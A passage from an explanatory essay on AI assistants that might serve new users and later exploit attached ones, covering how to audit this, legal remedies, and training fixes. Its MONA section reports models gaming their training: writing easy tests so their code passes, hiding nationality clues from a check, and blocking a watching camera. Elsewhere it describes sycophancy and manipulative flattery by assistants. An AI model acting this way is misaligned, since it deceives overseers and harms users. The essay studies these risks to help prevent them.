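These appeals make it harder for users to leave when they try to, if only for a few minutes. They fit the definition of exploitation better than a labelled ad does, because the user has just said they want to go. But the experiments used short chats set up for the purpose, so they can't show whether apps put more pressure on people who have grown attached over months.

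### Which manipulation users notice

Users can punish an assistant for manipulating them only if they recognise it. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people eleven conversations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected to false claims of authority, intrusive questions, unfounded agreement and signs of a commercial agenda. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal for a chatbot, especially when concentrating on a task or doubting their own judgement.

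Most participants resisted replies they saw as deceptive, but a smaller group knowingly accepted or even preferred some manipulative replies because they found them comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some participants blamed the company for the manipulation, others the model, and others the users themselves. A company's reputation suffers less if people blame the model or themselves.

The sample is small, and the study made detection easier than it would be in real life by placing a neutral reply next to each manipulative one. Someone who asks an assistant about kettles sees only one answer. The side-by-side comparison may explain why participants spotted commercial agendas that most people in the book experiment missed.

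### Which conditions for the shift are present

ChatGPT already meets some of the conditions that make it profitable to serve users first and exploit them later. Others are missing, or nobody outside OpenAI can measure them.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the user pays | Present, and growing quickly |
| The system can recognise established users | Present where it uses past chats, though there is no evidence that it uses them to find people who won't leave |
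| Leaving is costly | Mixed, since many people use several assistants but stored memory is hard to move |
| Users can't easily detect worse advice | Probably present, judging by the experiments |
| The system's choices depend on what advertisers pay | Present for the choice of ads, but absent for answers if OpenAI keeps its promise |
| Reputation does not restrain the company | Largely absent, since critics are watching closely and at least one major rival advertises its lack of ads |
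| The company gives little weight to distant losses | Unknown |
| Established users get worse treatment than new ones | Unmeasured |

The fifth condition matters most, because the others do little harm unless the system that writes the answers has a reason to favour a seller. Whether it holds depends on a promise that OpenAI can change and users can't check. Because users can't check, reputation is a weaker safeguard than it looks. OpenAI would lose a lot of trust if it openly sold its recommendations, but not if they had a slight bias that hardly anyone noticed.

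Evidence on the last condition would be the most direct, but it could be misread. If older accounts saw more ads, for example, that might only be because their owners ask more questions about shopping. It would be much more worrying if a new user and an established user with the same needs asked the same question about kettles, and the established user got the worse recommendation.

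## Detecting the shift and making it unprofitable

An auditor could test whether the kettle shop exploits its established customers by asking its assistant the same question from new accounts and from three-year-old accounts. Every request would state the same needs and budget and be sent at the same time from the same place. The auditor would compare the prices, how well each recommended kettle met the stated needs, and how hard the assistant pushed it. The people scoring the answers should not know which accounts received them.

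### Separating account age from chance

Two accounts can get different answers by chance. Hannak, Soeller and colleagues controlled for this in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014) by running two identical accounts alongside the one they wanted to test. Suppose two identical new accounts get different kettles 20% of the time, while a new account and an old one get different kettles 35% of the time. The extra 15 percentage points come from differences between the accounts. This method shows how common personalisation is, but not which answers it affected. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites a study that used a similar control account and found personalisation in 11.7% of Google results.

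Without the duplicate account, an auditor could mistake an A/B test for personalisation. Hannak and colleagues found that Expedia and Hotels.com steered some users towards more expensive hotels in such tests.

Chance matters even more with AI assistants. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, three times each. Depending on the service, 27% to 40% of the questions got answers that called a product "the best" in some repeats but not in others. The study also sent the questions through developer interfaces, which are easier to automate. ChatGPT's website and developer interface had only 12% of their cited web domains in common, so an auditor has to test the product that consumers use.

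If the assistant recommended the expensive kettle to 20% of new accounts and 30% of old ones, an auditor would need about 290 accounts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Querying the assistant 290 times from one old account would not be enough, because that would measure the effect of only one customer's history.

### What the comparison can miss

An established customer may get a more expensive recommendation for honest reasons, such as having bought high-end appliances before. *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (2026) finds that describing the user to a chatbot changes which brands it recommends, even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of flattery in language models, separates the effect of a profile that matches the user from the effect of having any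 personal history. An auditor could borrow this design by giving some old accounts a history of buying appliances and others an equally long history about gardening. If both groups got worse kettles than new accounts, the customer's taste in appliances probably wouldn't explain the difference.

Price gaps can also have innocent causes. Oxera's *Loyal, lazy or time poor?* points out that when costs fall over time, companies can offer newer customers better deals.

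Early adopters also differ from people who join later. They may be richer or keener on gadgets, so an auditor comparing volunteers' accounts could mistake the effects of these differences for the effects of time on the platform. To avoid this, the auditor could open a batch of test accounts every few months and have them all behave alike. But the oldest accounts would take three years to mature, and the platform might close them before then. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports many bans during early trials, although the final set-up lost only one account.

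A comparison between accounts also can't detect a change that makes the service worse for everybody at once. To detect that, the auditor needs to repeat a fixed set of requests every month and score the answers by the same standard. The best kettle on sale changes, so the scorers would have to judge each answer against what was available that month. Some of the requests should stay secret, or the company could tune the assistant to do well on them.

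The company itself could run a stronger test by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version for years, much as Facebook has kept some users out of its experiments. It would have to count everyone originally assigned to each group, including those who left. Otherwise, the new version could look good only because the people it harmed most had left.

### Audits by account age so far

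No one appears to have published an audit comparing how an AI assistant treats older and newer accounts. The closest study, *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025), had 800 people put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time in tests without user history, but 35% of the time in people's own accounts. The study did not compare accounts by age or show whether anyone got worse advice.

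Jain and Park come closer to testing the effect of a long relationship in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). They collected two weeks of conversations from 38 users and found that models were often more inclined to agree with a user when given that user's history. Memory profiles had the largest effect, raising this tendency by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models also became more agreeable when given invented conversations that had nothing to do with the user. So history can make an assistant's behaviour worse even without a commercial motive.

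There are more examples from online shopping, though most are single comparisons.

- According to Sixth Tone, Amazon was offering DVDs to new users at lower prices than to older ones as early as 2000.
- CGTN's *Chinese internet giants face techlash from consumers and regulators* (2020) describes a Beijing shopper who saw a price fall by 25 yuan when she switched from her VIP account to a newly registered one.
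- Chongqing Evening News' *黄金会员比普通会员贵211元 APP订酒店遭遇大数据杀熟* (2024) reports that a travel app quoted a gold member 2,910 yuan for a hotel room and an ordinary member 2,699 yuan. The app's customer service said that newly registered users get a discount.

None of these comparisons used a duplicate account, so chance could explain some of the differences. More careful work by Hannak and colleagues found mixed results. Priceline changed its search results according to what an account had clicked on and bought, while Cheaptickets and Orbitz charged logged-in members less for some hotels. But the researchers built up each account's history for only a week, far too short a time to imitate a loyal customer.

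Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* describes a much larger 2026 test in which 174 volunteers checked Uber and Lyft prices. On a typical route, the highest group of prices was 42.4% above the lowest. The test did not separate long-standing riders from new ones. Both companies deny personalising their base fares, and Uber objects that two trips with the same endpoints are not the same trip if market conditions have changed. But they do personalise discounts, including offers for new riders and for people who have stopped using the app, neither of which would go to a rider who keeps using it.

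The best evidence on how prices vary with the length of a customer relationship is still the FCA's work on British insurers, because the regulator could demand company records. Similar evidence may become available for ChatGPT. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers access to data. They could ask for recommendations and ad exposure broken down by account age.

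### How large a remedy has to be

In the worked example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 serves newcomers and exploits attached users. Any one of these changes would make it keep serving users after they become attached.

| What changes | In the example | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Departure rate of attached users when exploited | 0.05 | Above 0.135 |
| Profit per period from exploiting | 3 | Below 1.64 |
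| Agent's ability to tell free users from attached ones | Perfect | None |

### Making it easier to leave

Data portability lets users take their data to another service, and interoperability lets different services work together. Both can make mistreated users more likely to leave. The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties have applied since March 2024, covers large platforms that the European Commission has designated as gatekeepers. These platforms must let users transfer the data they provide or generate, for free and in real time. Designated messaging services must also connect with smaller ones that request it, so people can switch without losing contact with their friends.

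The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival. As adopted, it bans switching charges from January 2027. But it lets companies withhold trade secrets, and it doesn't clearly entitle users to what an assistant has inferred about them. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* argues that governments should explore applying portability rules to AI agents before people become locked in.

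There is little evidence yet on whether either EU law has made people more likely to leave after bad treatment. Older evidence from the American phone market is more encouraging. Carriers there cut prices once business customers could keep their toll-free numbers when they switched.

Easier switching can backfire if it also makes well-treated users leave more often. Suppose it adds two percentage points to both departure rates, so that attached users leave at a rate of 3% when served and 7% when exploited. Exploiting them still triples the profit but now multiplies the departure rate by only 2.3 instead of 5, so even a fully patient company would exploit them. Easier switching therefore works best when users can tell that they are being treated worse. It also does little for people who never compare services, as Google's users showed by rarely changing their default search engine.

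### Promises and penalties

A company could promise in its contract to give established users the same terms as new ones, and to pay compensation if it doesn't. The law can impose a similar duty, as Britain did for insurance prices. A deposit that the company loses if it exploits users would also reduce its gain from doing so.

The penalty has to be large if exploitation is rarely caught. In the worked example, it must average more than 1.36 per period of exploitation, including periods that go undetected. If an investigator catches 1% of those periods, the penalty for each one caught has to exceed 136, or 68 times the extra profit. Audits that caught more of them would allow much smaller penalties.

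Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, bars unreasonable differences in treatment by automated systems. But consumers very rarely win cases over such treatment, according to *从消费者权到个人信息保护* (温 and 朱, 2025).

Sixth Tone's *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) describes an exception from 2021. A long-standing Trip.com customer had paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a hotel room listed at just under 1,400, and a court awarded her nearly 4,800 yuan, about three times the overcharge. But if only one in 100 overcharged customers won the same amount, the company would pay an average of 48 yuan for each overcharge of about 1,500.

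Disclosure rules could help people bring such cases. The Capitol Forum's *The Political Economy of Widespread Algorithmic Retail Price Discrimination* notes that New York's rule took effect after a court ruling in October 2025. Sellers there must say when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. But the notice doesn't reveal whether loyalty raised or lowered the price, and like a promise about prices, it does nothing about bad recommendations.

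### Hiding account age from the algorithm

An algorithm that can't tell free users from attached ones has to treat them alike. In the worked example, it would then serve everyone.

This result depends on the company starting with newcomers. A company that already has many attached users might exploit everyone instead. At a discount factor of 0.95, a company that switches from serving to exploiting gains 14.0 per attached user and loses 7.9 per free user. Ignoring future users, exploiting everyone is more profitable if more than 36% of current users are attached. In that case, hiding account age would make newcomers worse off without helping anyone else.

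It is also hard to remove every sign of a long relationship. CDT's *How Advanced AI Systems Are Personalized* (2025) lists the ways personal information can influence an assistant's answers, including past conversations, long-term memory, account settings and further training of the model. Blocking all of them would make the assistant much less useful. The shop could instead give the history to the part of the system that identifies the customer's needs and withhold it from the part that sets prices or chooses promotions.

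China has tried to do something similar by law. In January 2026 it banned platforms from charging long-term or repeat users more than new customers, according to China Daily. A product manager interviewed by Sixth Tone expects platforms to respond by keeping the listed price the same and giving new users larger coupons.

Equal treatment may not be the right goal where a company has little competition. Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports that in ride-hailing, market power accounts for most of the harm to riders and drivers, and that personal prices can sometimes reduce that harm. However, those prices reflected how much riders minded waiting, not how likely they were to stay.

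### Training that limits foresight

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) removes this link by optimizing each action only for its immediate reward, as if the discount factor were 0. An overseer, either a person or another model, adds an approval score based on a prediction of how useful the action will be later, not on what actually happens.

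In the worked example, only removing the agent's foresight would make things worse, because an agent with a discount factor of 0 exploits everyone. Exploiting earns 3 and serving earns 1, so the overseer's approval must score serving more than 2 points higher than exploiting. The agent then serves newcomers because the overseer approves of honest advice, and it gets no credit for profits from exploiting them later.

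Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which an agent could use an early step to cheat later. The first two used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a simple grid game.

| Task | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | Wrote easy tests and programs that did badly on stricter ones | Wrote programs that did better on the stricter tests |
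| Remove nationality from a loan application, then decide on the loan | Hid clues to nationality in the rewritten text | Made decisions that did not depend on nationality |
| Push one block into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Scored once, as intended |

In the loan task, the model trained in the ordinary way described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, without mentioning nationality. Hiding account age could fail in the same way. If the kettle shop trained one model to summarise customers and another to sell to them, and rewarded both for profit, the summaries could reveal which customers were attached even if they never mentioned account age.

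An agent trained with MONA generally gets less of its training reward than one trained the ordinary way. In the loan task, the MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality, while the ordinary agent scored higher by using it. The larger drawback is that a MONA agent won't learn a good long-term strategy if the overseer can't see why it would work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore don't recommend MONA for today's systems and advise better monitoring first.

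MONA also can't prevent harm that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or recommending the wrong kettle to a customer who is already attached. Preventing that depends on the overseer, who here works for the shop. The source of the approval matters too. When the researchers let a fixed model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval score, the agent started hiding nationality again. Similarly, a shop that based approval on measured customer lifetime value could bring back the incentive to create attachment. An outer loop that keeps whichever version of the assistant earns most over a year could do the same.

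Path-specific objectives let the agent plan ahead but remove one route to reward. Good advice to a newcomer can raise later profit by keeping the customer or by making them attached. With the method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), a designer could mark attachment as a "delicate state" that the agent should have no incentive to control. Training then uses a causal model to credit the agent only for effects along permitted routes, as if attachment had developed without the agent's influence.

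*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) says that an agent has an incentive to control attachment if influencing attachment alone would affect its reward. A path-specific objective removes this incentive. The agent would have no reason, for example, to store a customer's history in a format that rivals can't read, and the company would give up the profit from doing so. Penalties on preference shifts apply a similar idea to users' tastes.

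The method needs an accurate model of how attachment forms, and a company willing to give up the profit from causing it. It also leaves the agent free to exploit people who become attached for other reasons. In the worked example, with a discount factor of 0.95, the method would not change the agent's policy. The agent would still serve newcomers to keep them, and would still exploit those who became attached.

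### Agents that work for the user

The remedies so far try to restrain an agent that works for the seller. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* proposes agents that users control and that act only in the users' interests. Such an agent could run on the user's own device or a private cloud server, compare shops before every purchase, and detect when a familiar one has got worse. It could also help people leave a social network together, or combine several messaging services into one group chat, so that leaving a service would cut them off from fewer people.

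The proposal relies on common technical standards, capable AI models that the big platforms don't own, and regulators who prevent platforms from blocking outside agents. It also suggests credentials certifying that an agent owes its user a duty of loyalty.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company could start by building agents for users and later change direction. That would be another serve-then-exploit policy, carried out through a product that has more information about its users than any shop does. Users would be safer running an open model on their own hardware, because the developer couldn't change that copy without their consent, but many would find this less convenient than a platform's assistant.

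Sellers can also influence an agent that is trying to be loyal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites the ABxLab experiment, in which changing product order, ratings or a short sales message caused large, predictable shifts in what AI shoppers chose. *Ads for Agents* examines ads in the results that outside tools return to an AI agent, where its user may never see them.

An agent can even harm its user by representing them too faithfully. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) argues that sellers can learn from an agent's behavior how much its user would pay, without tracking the user. If the agent rejects every cheap kettle because its user cares about build quality, the seller can infer that the user would probably pay $45.
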